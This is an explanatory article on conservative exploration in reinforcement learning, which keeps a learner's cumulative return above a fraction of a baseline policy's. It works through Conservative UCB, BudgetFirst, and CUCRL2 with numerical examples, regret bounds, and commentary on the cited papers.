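# Conservative exploration: reinforcement learning that keeps its returns above a fraction of a baseline policy's

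## The problem: learning a better policy without losing much of the current one's return

Conservative exploration is a branch of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to make better decisions through trial and error, guided by rewards. It applies when a system already runs on an acceptable policy, called the baseline. The learner looks for a better policy, but its total return must always be at least a fixed fraction of what the baseline would have earned by then.

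*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem through an invented company, Zonlex, which earns a small reward for every click on its landing page. Its best engineers developed the current page over years. The manager suspects that another page would earn much more and wants a learning algorithm to find it. But Zonlex needs cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point, and the manager has heard that standard algorithms experiment "wildly" at first.

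Internet companies usually test alternative pages on a small share of their traffic for a limited time. This caps the loss, but if the two best pages earn nearly the same, telling them apart can take very long, and stopping early gives up the possible gain. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in dialogue systems, educational games and factory production, where straying far from established practice can be too dangerous.

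### Bandits, decision processes and regret

Zonlex's problem is a multi-armed bandit. In each round the learner picks one of several options, or arms, and receives a noisy reward whose mean depends only on that arm. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The page already in use is the default arm. The running example comes from the simulations of Wu and colleagues, where the default arm has a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative has 0.6 and three others have 0.4.

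Unlike a bandit, a Markov decision process (MDP) describes problems in which an action can affect later options. For example, a shop that orders too much stock this month starts the next month with a full storeroom. An MDP has a set of states (here, how many items are in stock), a set of actions (how many to order) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. The learner does not know these probabilities in advance. In the episodic version, the process runs for a fixed number of steps, H, and then starts again.

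A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value V(π) is the average total reward it earns per episode. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*), so the same notation covers both. V_b is the baseline's value, per round in a bandit and per episode in an MDP. The baseline gap Δ_0 is the best policy's value minus V_b. In the running example, V_b = 0.5 and Δ_0 = 0.1.

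The standard measure of a learner is its regret, the return it has lost by comparison with playing the best policy from the start. If the learner plays policies π_1, π_2 and so on, its regret after n rounds is

R_n = n(V_b + Δ_0) − [V(π_1) + … + V(π_n)].

A learner that never improves on a mediocre policy has regret proportional to n after n rounds. A good learner's regret grows more slowly, typically like √n, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

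A learner that knows none of the arms' means can use confidence intervals to choose among them. After N pulls of an arm, the average observed reward lies, with high probability, within a margin of the true mean. That margin shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many pulls. The algorithm UCB (for "upper confidence bound") follows the principle of optimism, always playing the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If that arm's mean is close to its upper bound, the learner loses little; otherwise the bound falls with further pulls until another arm's is higher. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that UCB's expected regret grows no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

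Two well-known algorithms extend optimism to MDPs. UCRL2 builds confidence regions around the unknown rewards and transition probabilities, then picks the policy that would collect the most reward in the most favourable MDP consistent with the data. UCBVI works backwards from the last step of an episode, estimating the future reward from each action in each state and adding an optimistic bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried. Before it has any data, it sets every estimate to H, the maximum return of an episode when each step's reward is at most 1.

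### The conservative constraint

None of this protects Zonlex's revenue. The conservative constraint does, by adding a condition that must hold at every time t:

V(π_1) + … + V(π_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · V_b.

The conservative level α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the baseline's return that the learner may lose. Zonlex's limit is α = 0.1, and a smaller α makes the constraint stricter. *Conservative Exploration in Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, the abstract of a 2020 workshop talk, ties the choice of α to how much risk the system's manager is willing to take. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the constraint from bandits to MDPs. For episodic problems, the constraint keeps the same form, with episodes in place of rounds.

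Equivalently, the learner's total loss against the baseline after t rounds may never exceed κt, where κ = αV_b is the allowed loss per round. With α = 0.1 and V_b = 0.5, κ is 0.05.

| Rounds | Baseline's expected return | Least the learner may have earned | Largest permitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |

The amount by which the learner's total exceeds the required minimum is its exploration budget.

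The constraint applies to sums of expected returns, so a streak of unlucky clicks does not violate it. Since the learner can only estimate those expectations, the usual guarantee is that, with high probability, the constraint holds at all times.

Because the constraint applies to total reward, a surplus from earlier rounds can make up for low reward later. Suppose the learner plays the default arm for 9,000 rounds and earns 4,500 in expectation. It could then earn nothing for the next 1,000 rounds and still have exactly the required 4,500. A manager might not accept this, and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead imposes a floor on every episode.

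A limit set as a fraction of the baseline's return depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward in the example leaves regret unchanged but raises V_b from 0.5 to 1.5, which triples the allowed loss. This hardly matters for Zonlex, because revenue has a natural zero. It matters a great deal when the only feedback is which of two items a user prefers, since such comparisons show differences in quality but no absolute level. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) therefore replaces the return with a score, the probability that an item beats the best one available, and applies the fraction to that score.

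The constraint doesn't require any learning. A policy that earned 0.45 a round forever would satisfy it, but its regret would grow by 0.15 every round. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) criticizes fractional constraints in general because they allow regret to grow in proportion to time. The difficulty is satisfying the constraint and keeping regret low at the same time.

### Why ordinary exploration fails, and why never exploring fails too

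Optimism steers the learner towards whatever it knows least about. UCB begins by pulling every arm once, because an untried arm has an infinite upper bound. If the learner first pulls one of the 0.4 arms in the running example, its expected total is 0.4, below the required 0.45, so it breaks the constraint in round one.

Wu and colleagues observe that UCB plays all arms about equally often until some of them prove inferior. Equal play of these five arms earns an average of 0.46 per round, which is just above the floor of 0.45 for α = 0.1 but below the floor of 0.475 for α = 0.05. With thirty arms at 0.4 instead of three, the average would drop to about 0.41, below both floors. This phase can also be long, because the number of pulls needed to rule out an arm grows with the inverse square of its distance from the best one. An arm that trails by 0.1 can take four times as many pulls as one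 that trails by 0.2.

Garcelon and colleagues simulated a shop with room for six items, in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. Over the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, plain UCRL2 violated the conservative condition a significant part of the time, especially when α was small, while their conservative variant never did.

In one of the preference experiments by Deb and colleagues, with fifty items on offer and α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner's cumulative score fell to 0.839 of the baseline's and stayed below the required 0.95 for roughly the first 100 of 10,000 rounds. A check at the end of the run would have missed this shortfall. But a company that needs revenue every day has to get through the early rounds, when the learner has not yet built up a surplus to offset its losses.

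The baseline policy can never break the constraint, because it earns V_b in every round, which is at least (1 − α)V_b whatever α is. But its regret after n rounds is nΔ_0, which in the running example is 10 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000, and keeps growing at the same rate. In a bandit, the learner also learns nothing about the other arms by playing the default one. In the same experiment by Deb and colleagues, always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of their conservative learner, which had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained one. Always following the baseline is optimal only when Δ_0 = 0, and the learner cannot know that without trying something else.

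### Neighbouring problems with similar names

Constrained MDPs are the easiest to confuse with conservative exploration, since both maximise reward under a constraint. In a constrained MDP, the constraint applies to a signal separate from the reward. A delivery service might maximise parcels per day subject to a cap on fuel. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) studies the bandit version, where in each round the learner observes the loss it tries to minimise and one or more costs, each with its own threshold.

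Such a limit can change which policy is best. For example, the fastest delivery plan may burn too much fuel, which rules it out permanently. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) therefore measures regret against the best safe policy rather than the best policy overall. The conservative constraint instead applies to return, the same quantity the learner is trying to maximize. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always complies, and the constraint restricts only how the learner reaches it. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that the conservative constraint applies to the learning algorithm, whereas a limit like the one on fuel applies to the optimal policy.

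Offline safe policy improvement also aims to do no worse than a baseline policy, but it works from a fixed log of the baseline's past decisions and must produce a policy that is, with high probability, at least as good as the baseline before anyone deploys it. Because it never explores, it can learn only from what the log contains. If a shop has never held more than four items, its records give little evidence of what holding six would bring in. A conservative learner can try holding six, while the constraint limits how much return it loses by exploring.

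Two other methods share little with conservative exploration except the word "conservative". Conservative policy iteration alternates between learning from collected data and running the improved policy, aiming to make each policy better than the last. Conservative Q-learning learns from logged data and deliberately keeps its value estimates low for actions that the data barely cover. Neither compares a running total of return with a fraction of a baseline's return.

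## The exploration budget in bandits

After t rounds, the learner's exploration budget is

B_t = V(π_1) + … + V(π_t) − (1 − α) · t · V_b,

and it must never become negative. In a bandit, V(π_1) is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round one, and so on.

Every round raises the required minimum by (1 − α)V_b, so a pull changes the budget by the arm's mean reward minus that amount. Pulling the default arm changes the budget by V_b − (1 − α)V_b = αV_b, which is the allowed loss κ. The arms in the running example compare as follows.

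| Arm | Mean reward | Change in budget per pull, α = 0.1 | Change in budget per pull, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.005 |
| Best alternative | 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.105 |
| Each of the other three | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.095 |

At α = 0.1, one default play adds enough to the budget for one pull of an arm with a mean of 0.4. At α = 0.01, the same pull takes 19 default plays. An arm slightly worse than the default can also add to the budget. With a mean of 0.47, it would add 0.02 per pull at α = 0.1.

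The learner doesn't know the alternatives' means in this table, and it can only learn about them by using some of its exploration budget. Wu and colleagues first assume that the learner knows V_b, which is reasonable when the default arm has been in use for a long time.

### BudgetFirst: save up, then explore

The most obvious approach is for Zonlex to keep its current page until it has built up enough surplus to cover any losses that exploration might cause afterwards. Wu and colleagues call this algorithm BudgetFirst and present it as the naive solution.

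It relies on a worst-case guarantee for UCB. With high probability, UCB's regret over n rounds stays below R_worst, which is of order √(Kn) up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of alternative arms. The best arm earns at least as much as the default, so UCB also falls at most R_worst behind the default. A budget of R_worst is therefore enough for the rest of the run. Each play of the default adds κ to the budget, so the first phase lasts R_worst/κ rounds.

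The first phase is long. In the running example with n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, R_worst is √(4 × 10,000) = 200, so the first phase takes 200/0.05 = 4,000 rounds, at a regret of 0.1 each. At α = 0.01 it would take 40,000 rounds, so the run would end before the learner explored at all.

The cost of saving is also multiplicative. BudgetFirst's worst-case regret is of order √(Kn)/κ, so a strict constraint inflates the whole √n term, and the damage grows with the horizon. (As Yang and colleagues later pointed out, a shorter first phase is enough, because the budget need not cover the whole horizon.)

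### Conservative UCB: test every trial before making it

The main algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, does not wait for a large reserve. It explores as soon as it can afford a single trial, and goes back to the default arm when it can't. In each round t it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean of every alternative arm. The lower end is never below 0, since mean rewards are not negative. For the default arm, both ends equal V_b.
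2. It finds the arm with the highest upper end. This is the arm UCB would play.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on what the budget would be after playing that arm. To do so, it adds up the lower ends for all the arms it has played so far, adds the candidate's lower end, and subtracts (1 − α) · t · V_b.
4. If the result is not negative, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

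Step 3 gives a certified budget, which is a lower bound on the true budget as long as the confidence intervals contain the true means. So playing a candidate that passes the test cannot break the constraint, and falling back to the default arm only adds to the budget. Wu and colleagues make the intervals wide enough to contain the true means for every arm at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the error probability δ.

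In the running example with α = 0.1, the learner starts with no exploration budget. UCB would try a new arm at once, but the lower end of an untried arm's confidence interval is 0, so the trial might earn nothing in expectation while the required minimum rises by 0.45. The test therefore fails, and the learner plays the default arm, which adds 0.05 to the budget. After nine default plays the budget is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, exactly enough to cover one trial, and the learner tries its first alternative in round ten.

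If that alternative is one of the 0.4 arms, the true budget after ten rounds is 0.40. The certified budget is 0, so the algorithm plays the default nine more times before the next trial.

At α = 0.01, a trial needs a budget of 0.495 and each default play adds only 0.005, so the first trial comes after 99 default plays. In general, an arm with a lower bound of 0 requires (1 − α)/α default plays per trial, so the learner initially spends a share α of its rounds on exploration. For Zonlex, this looks much like the usual practice of testing new pages on 10% of the traffic, except that Conservative UCB automatically widens the test as evidence comes in.

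Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the same kind of test to the rewards the learner has actually received, assuming that the next pull will yield zero reward. This also requires nine default plays before the first trial.

### Old trials gain value

The certified budget starts well below the true one, but it can catch up. In step 3 the algorithm values every past pull at the arm's current lower bound, not the bound at the time of the pull. As an arm's interval tightens, the credit for all its earlier pulls goes up.

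How quickly this happens depends on the width of the intervals. The simpler of the two formulas in Wu and colleagues gives a margin of √(2 log(KN³/δ)/N) after N pulls, for rewards about as noisy as a standard normal variable. With four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, an arm that averages 0.6 needs about 140 pulls before its lower bound rises above 0. The next table shows that arm's account at α = 0.1, assuming its observed average stays at 0.6.

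| Pulls of the 0.6 arm | Lower bound | Certified return from these pulls | Required return (0.45 per pull) | Default plays needed to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 900 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 17 | 90 | 1,460 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 89 | 180 | 1,820 |
| 800 | 0.32 | 259 | 360 | 2,030 |
| 1,600 | 0.40 | 636 | 720 | 1,670 |
| 3,200 | 0.45 | 1,448 | 1,440 | 0 |

The first 200 pulls count for 17 right after the learner makes them and for 44 after it makes 200 more. If each pull were always counted at the lower bound from its own round, the first 400 would count for only about 36 in total, and covering the gap would take about 2,900 default plays instead of 1,820.

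The last column rises to roughly 2,000 and then drops to zero, so a good arm builds up a limited shortfall while the learner is still unsure about it, and eventually makes it up. The three 0.4 arms also build up shortfalls, which they never make up, but UCB pulls them less and less often.

Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, measured the effect of this revaluation separately. The setting differs from that of Wu and colleagues. Rewards depend linearly on five features, the learner doesn't know the baseline's value, and each run has 200 rounds at α = 0.05. When the learner's only prior data came from the baseline, an algorithm that froze each credit at its original value fell back to the baseline in 91.8% of rounds. Recertifying past decisions with the current data cut this to 12.1% and raised the average reward from 1.001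 to 1.019 times the baseline's, compared with 1.027 for a learner with no constraint.

The gains from revaluation are probably smaller than these when the arms are separate. In a linear model, pulling one arm also gives information about the others, so one observation can raise the credit for many different past decisions, whereas in an ordinary bandit it can raise the credit only for the same arm.

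Cheng's algorithm also keeps the older certificate whenever the new one is worse. This doesn't endanger the constraint, since the older certificate still shows that the true budget was not negative at that point. Conservative UCB doesn't keep older certificates, so a run of unlucky rewards can lower the value it assigns to earlier pulls and force extra default plays.

### Why the penalty is additive

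Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues states what all this costs. Write Δ_i for the difference between the best arm's mean and that of alternative i, and L for the logarithmic term in the confidence intervals at the horizon n. With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and its regret is at most

Σ (4L/Δ_i + Δ_i) + 2(K + 1)Δ_0/κ + (6L/κ) · Σ Δ_0/max{Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i}.

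The first sum runs over the alternatives that are worse than the best arm, and is the usual regret of UCB. The other two terms are the price of the default plays. The ratio in the last sum is never more than 2, and it is much smaller when the default arm is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse. In the worst case the whole bound is of order

√(nKL) + KL/κ.

Here κ divides only the second term, which grows with n only through the logarithm L. Without constants and logarithms, the running example at α = 0.1 gives 200 + 80 = 280 for n = 10,000, compared with 4,000 for BudgetFirst. At a million rounds it gives 2,080, compared with 40,000. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of this kind in the worst case.

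The proof bounds the number of default plays by looking at the last round in which the learner played the default arm. If the default arm is not the best one and the intervals are valid, some alternative's interval always has an upper end above V_b, so the learner plays the default arm only when the safety test fails. The certified budget was therefore negative in that last round, which means that the learner's total savings, κ for each default play, did not cover the debts of the other arms.

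The debt of arm i after N_i pulls is roughly

N_i · [(1 − α)V_b − μ_i] + √(L · N_i),

where μ_i is its mean. The first part is what the arm really lost against the required minimum, and the second is the allowance for uncertainty. If the mean is below (1 − α)V_b, both parts grow with every pull, but UCB stops choosing the arm after about 4L/Δ_i² pulls, so the debt is at most of order L/Δ_i. If the mean is above (1 − α)V_b, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the square root. The debt then has a peak, as in the table, where it comes after roughly 800 pulls.

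Either way, each arm's debt has an upper bound that depends on n only through L. Adding these bounds and dividing by κ bounds the number of default plays before the last one. Multiplying by Δ_0, the regret of each default play, gives the penalty.

One step of the written proof subtracts the confidence margin from the true mean once to get the lower bound. It should subtract the margin twice, because the observed average may itself lie a full margin below the mean. Correcting this changes the constant 6 but not the form of the bound.

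The constants in the bound are large. For the running example with n = 10,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 1/10,000, the last term alone is about 23,000, while a learner that never explored would have a regret of only 1,000. The full bound falls below the regret of never exploring at around 350,000 rounds. The theorem therefore shows how the penalty scales with α and n, but it is little help in estimating what a company would lose in its first few thousand rounds.

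The same algorithm can satisfy the constraint in expectation instead of with high probability. Wu and colleagues set δ = 1/n and run it with a slightly stricter level, α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Even if the learner earned nothing in the rare case that its confidence intervals are invalid, its expected return would be at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) = 1 − α times the baseline's. The order of the regret stays the same. For α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, α′ is about 0.0999.

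### Better choices when the test fails

Playing the default arm is safe but uninformative, and at α = 0.1 nine of the first ten rounds go this way.

As an alternative, Wu and colleagues suggest playing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound when the test fails. The default arm's lower bound is V_b, so the chosen arm's lower bound is at least V_b. If the intervals are valid, playing it adds at least κ to the budget and causes no more regret than the default arm would. They prefer this version in practice, but say it improves regret by at most a constant factor.

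They give two intuitive reasons and omit the full proof. First, the bound for the simpler algorithm already matches the lower bound up to a logarithm, so little can be gained in the worst case. Second, UCB pulls its arms about equally often at first, so by the time one arm's lower bound has passed V_b, the others are close to passing it or dropping out, and the simpler algorithm will soon stop falling back anyway. In the running example, with the margin used in the table above, the lower bound of the 0.6 arm passes 0.5 only after about 7,500 pulls, so the change would hardly matter in a run of 10,000 rounds.

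An anonymous reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper found the first of these reasons unconvincing. The reviewer also asked why the algorithm did not play the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the safety test. This would keep the learner exploring even when UCB's first choice is too risky.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues tested essentially that rule in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020). They simulated ten arms with random means over a million rounds, with α = 0.05 and the fourth-best arm as the baseline. They reported the one problem, out of 70, in which their own full algorithm gained least. On that problem, the rule reduced the regret of Conservative UCB by 12% and was much more effective than playing the arm with the best lower bound.

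Changing the safety test helped more. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each arm, as if all the estimates could be too high at once. Garcelon and colleagues instead subtract one margin from the total reward received so far. With four arms pulled 100 times each, the separate margins add up to 4 × √100 = 40 units, while a single margin for 400 pulls is √400 = 20. This change alone cut regret by 43%, and the two changes together cut it by more than 51%.

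The simulations also included an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB, which checks the constraint using the true means that a real learner doesn't know. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. This strongly suggests that the constraint itself adds little regret in such problems, and that most of the extra regret comes from the learner's inability to prove that it is complying.

With preference feedback, the default fallback is just as uninformative, since comparing the baseline with itself gives either result with equal probability. To avoid this, Deb and colleagues use the fact that their constraint counts only the better item of each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. When their algorithm for linear utilities falls back, it pairs the baseline with the promising item whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain, so it keeps learning while it rebuilds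 its budget.

### The simulations of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues compared Conservative UCB with ordinary UCB, BudgetFirst and Unbalanced MOSS on the running example. They set δ = 1/n throughout, and each data point is an average of about 4,000 repetitions.

The first experiment used a fixed horizon of 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. As α approached zero, Conservative UCB's average regret got worse relative to UCB's. BudgetFirst did poorly because it has to build a large budget before it explores. At α = 1 the constraint has no effect, but the version of Conservative UCB that knows V_b still did better than the version that has to estimate it, because knowing one arm's mean helps any bandit algorithm. Overall, the difference between those two versions was fairly small.

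The second experiment fixed α at 0.1 and ran the algorithms for up to 100,000 rounds. Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, as expected if the penalty is additive, since a nearly fixed loss matters less over more rounds. Both experiments use a single set of means, with a default arm only slightly below the best, so they confirm the theory's predictions in one favourable case and don't show how the algorithms rank in general.

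*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) protects the default arm differently. Its algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, is a variant of UCB that takes a regret target B_i for each arm, which is the most the learner should lose, up to a constant factor, compared with always playing that arm. An arm with a small target gets a wider confidence margin and a smaller deduction from its score, so the algorithm favours it. Lattimore proves that favouring an arm in this way leads to high regret elsewhere, because if the worst-case regret against one arm is B, then for some other arm it must be at least of order nK/B.

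Wu and colleagues set the targets to balance the two. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, their formula gives about 143 for the default arm and 280 for each alternative. With these targets, Unbalanced MOSS performed very well on expected regret, significantly better than Conservative UCB. But it limits the loss against the default arm only in expectation and only at the end of the run. It also requires both V_b and the horizon in advance. It doesn't make the learner build up an exploration budget before its first trials, and it violated the constraint in the early rounds.

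## When actions change the state: the conservative UCRL2 algorithm

In a bandit, pulling a given arm changes the exploration budget by the same amount every time, and the default arm always adds κ. Neither is true once actions change the state.

Suppose a machine earns 1 in every step it is running and 0 in every step it is down. Under the baseline policy, it has a one-in-ten chance per step of switching between the two, so in the long run it is running half the time and earns 0.5 per step. The learner then tries an action that earns 1 from a running machine, as the baseline does, but always leaves it down. The action loses nothing in that step, but it lowers the expected total earnings by 4.5 even if the learner follows the baseline afterwards. This is because a machine that starts down earns 5 less in total under the baseline than one that starts running, and the baseline would have left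 the machine running nine times out of ten.

Falling back to the baseline doesn't fix this immediately. With α = 0.1, the required minimum rises by 0.45 per step. If the machine is down when the fallback begins, its expected reward stays below 0.45 for the first eleven steps, so the budget keeps shrinking. The budget takes about 50 steps to return to its level before the fallback, or about 500 steps with α = 0.01.

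Garcelon and colleagues, who brought the conservative constraint to MDPs, point to both problems. They had to decide what the constraint should compare before they could design an algorithm.

### Candidate constraints

The bandit constraint adds up the mean rewards of the arms played. The closest equivalent in an MDP that never restarts uses each policy's gain, its average reward per step over an infinitely long run. The baseline's gain g_b replaces V_b, and the allowed loss per step is κ = αg_b. Over t steps, the gains of the policies played must add up to at least (1 − α) · t · g_b.

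A policy may at first earn much less than its gain. If the machine starts out down, for example, the baseline earns about 2.8 in expectation over ten steps, rather than the 5 its gain implies. A learner that keeps changing policies may never get past this early stretch. Suppose a long corridor has a reward at each end, and two policies each walk to a different end and stay there. Both have a high gain, but a learner that starts in the middle and alternates between them every few steps reaches neither reward, even though it satisfies the constraint.

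A condition on the rewards actually received would be stricter, but no algorithm can guarantee it, because even the best policy can have bad luck while the baseline has good luck. Allowing for luck would require a slack of order √t. Garcelon and colleagues object that this loosens the condition over time, which is true in absolute terms, although the slack shrinks relative to the total return.

Taking the expectation of both sides removes the effect of chance. The learner's side then averages over everything the algorithm might have done, including the policies it would have chosen if its data had been different. This condition is reasonable, but the learner can't check it because it sees only one run. It could estimate a model of the MDP and simulate itself in that model many times, but this would take an enormous amount of computation, and the model's error would add up over every step.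 If the error per step falls like 1/√t, the error in the estimated total grows like √t.

The version that Garcelon and colleagues adopted takes the sequence of policies the learner actually played and asks what that sequence would earn on average from the same initial state s_1:

E[r_1 + … + r_t | s_1, π_1, …, π_t] ≥ (1 − α) · E[r_1 + … + r_t | s_1, baseline].

The learner's choice of policies depends on random data, so the guarantee holds with high probability. The condition uses sums of reward, which include the early rewards that gains leave out, and the learner can estimate these sums from what it has seen. The condition also matches the bandit constraint, which adds up the means of the chosen arms regardless of why the learner chose them. It depends on how often this sequence of policies would leave a machine down, so a machine that happens to be down now doesn't in itself count against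 the learner.

If the process restarts every H steps, most of the difficulty disappears, because an earlier policy can't leave a later one in a bad state. Both sides of the condition become sums of values, so it takes the same form as in a bandit. When the starting state varies between episodes, Garcelon and colleagues compare the two sides from the same starting states.

### Gain, bias and span

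Without restarts, the learner needs a way to get from a policy's gain to what it earns in a limited time. The missing piece is the policy's bias h(s), the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of its gain when it starts in state s. If policy π starts in s and runs for t steps, then

expected return = t · g(π) + h(s) − E[h(s_{t+1})].

The baseline's bias is +2.5 when the machine is running and −2.5 when it is down. The span of the bias, sp, is the difference between its highest and lowest values, here 5. From any starting state, a policy π therefore earns between t · g(π) − sp and t · g(π) + sp over t steps. A policy with a large span earns much less if it starts in a bad state.

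Garcelon and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's gain and bias from historical data, though they also sketch a version that estimates them.

### CUCRL2 step by step

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety test to UCRL2. It divides the run into phases (usually called episodes, although the process doesn't restart between them) and keeps to one policy for a whole phase. At the start of each phase it does the following:

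1. Like UCRL2, it uses confidence intervals to define a set of plausible MDPs.
2. It finds the optimistic policy, the one with the highest gain in the most favourable MDP in the set.
3. It evaluates that same policy in the least favourable MDP in the set, which gives a pessimistic gain and a pessimistic bias.
4. It uses these to compute a lower confidence bound on the exploration budget throughout the coming phase. If the bound is not negative, it plays the optimistic policy. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

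Step 1 also uses data from the fallback phases. Unlike in a bandit, playing the baseline is informative, because every transition improves the model.

Extended value iteration does the calculations in steps 2 and 3. For the pessimistic evaluation, it starts with a value of 0 for every state. Each pass then sets a state's value to the lowest reward the confidence intervals allow, plus the expected value of the next state under the worst transition probabilities they allow. After enough passes, all the values rise by nearly the same amount each time. This amount, less a small deduction for numerical error, is the pessimistic gain g⁻, and the differences between the states' values give the pessimistic bias. With high probability, ℓ steps of the policy earn at least ℓg⁻ minus the span of that bias, whatever the starting state. The optimistic version uses the highest rewards and the best transition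 probabilities, and also picks the best action in each state.

UCRL2 ends a phase when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The length of a phase is therefore unknown in advance, but the test has to cover the whole phase. To limit that length, CUCRL2 adds a second stopping rule from *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues, 2017). Each phase can be at most one step longer than the one before, so phase k lasts at most k steps.

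Write ℓ_j for the length of phase j, and g_j⁻ and sp_j for the pessimistic gain and span of its policy. For a fallback phase these are simply g_b and sp_b, the baseline's own gain and span. The optimistic policy for phase k passes the test if

Σ_{j<k} [ℓ_j · (g_j⁻ − (1 − α)g_b) − sp_j] − sp_b − sp_k + (ℓ_{k−1} + 1) · min{0, g_k⁻ − (1 − α)g_b} ≥ 0.

The sum is the budget that the learner can guarantee from earlier phases. The term sp_b covers the possibility that the comparison run earns more than its gain would predict. The last two terms account for the new policy. If the policy's pessimistic gain is below the required (1 − α)g_b, the test uses the longest possible phase length. If the gain is above that level, the test counts none of the surplus in advance, because the phase might end after a single step.

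The test that Garcelon and colleagues printed can't be the one they meant. In the terms for past phases, it subtracts g_b, where the derivation gives (1 − α)g_b. A fallback phase then contributes ℓ_j · (g_b − g_b) − sp_b, which is negative however long the phase lasts. The first test fails because no budget exists yet, and each fallback lowers the total further, so the learner plays the baseline forever. Their regret proof only works with the factor 1 − α, and it includes sp_k, which the printed test also leaves out. Both omissions look like write-up errors, since the algorithm clearly did explore in their experiments.

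A fallback is obviously safe in a bandit, but it might not be here, because the baseline may start from a bad state and lose up to sp_b before it recovers. The test has no term for this loss, but the guarantee still holds because the test subtracts an extra sp_b elsewhere. It subtracts sp_b for the first phase, which is always a fallback, and sp_b again for the comparison run. These two runs follow the same policy from the same state, so together they can be off by at most one sp_b. The other sp_b covers the loss from the latest return to the baseline.

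### What the spans do to the budget

In the inventory problem of Garcelon and colleagues, the simulated shop with room for six items, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. A fallback phase of ℓ steps therefore adds 0.565αℓ − 0.651 to the certified budget. To increase the budget, the phase must last at least 12 steps at α = 0.1 and at least 116 steps at α = 0.01.

Early phases are much shorter than that, because phase k lasts at most k steps. At α = 0.1, the first eleven fallbacks all lower the certified budget, and later fallbacks have to make up the loss. The table shows how long this takes in the best case, where the doubling rule never cuts a phase short.

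| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed loss κ per step | 0.0565 | 0.00565 |
| Shortest fallback phase that adds certified budget | 12 steps | 116 steps |
| Baseline steps before the certified budget is positive | about 300 | about 27,000 |
| The same, if consecutive fallbacks count as one run | 24 | 231 |

The last row shows that most of this delay comes from subtracting a span for each fallback phase. Consecutive fallback phases form one uninterrupted run of the baseline, which can lose its span only once, so the learner builds a reserve against losses that cannot occur.

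Deducting one span per phase also affects the regret bound. The cap on phase length, which makes the test computable, limits phase k to k steps, so a run of T steps has at least about √(2T) phases, or 374 for T = 70,000. The total deduction therefore grows at least as fast as √T. Under the doubling rule alone, the number of phases would grow only logarithmically, because each visit count can double only about log T times.

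### How often the learner falls back

Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step and has regret of order √T. This regret is the sum of UCRL2's own regret, a loss of Δ_0 for each step of baseline play (where Δ_0 is now the best gain minus g_b), and a term proportional to the baseline's span times √T.

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter D is the average time it takes to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the worst pair of states. The worst-case diameter Υ is the same quantity for the slowest policy. UCRL2's regret is of order DS√(AT), and up to logarithmic factors the number of baseline steps is at most of order

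(D + Υ + sp_b) · √(SAT)/κ + S²A · (D + Υ)²/κ².

They conclude that being conservative doesn't hinder learning, since UCRL2's regret is also of order √T. This is right about the growth in T, but it understates the effect of α. Here κ divides a √T term, whereas in the bound for Conservative UCB it divides only a term that is nearly constant in the number of rounds. A strict constraint therefore inflates the regret bound at every horizon, as it does for BudgetFirst. No lower bound shows this is unavoidable. The √T in that term comes partly from the spans, one for each phase, and partly from an allowance for random transitions, which the proof computes over the whole run instead of only the exploratory part.

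The bound is also far too loose to predict anything in the inventory problem. At α = 0.1, one of its smaller terms alone allows about 300,000 baseline steps, but the whole run has only 70,000 steps.

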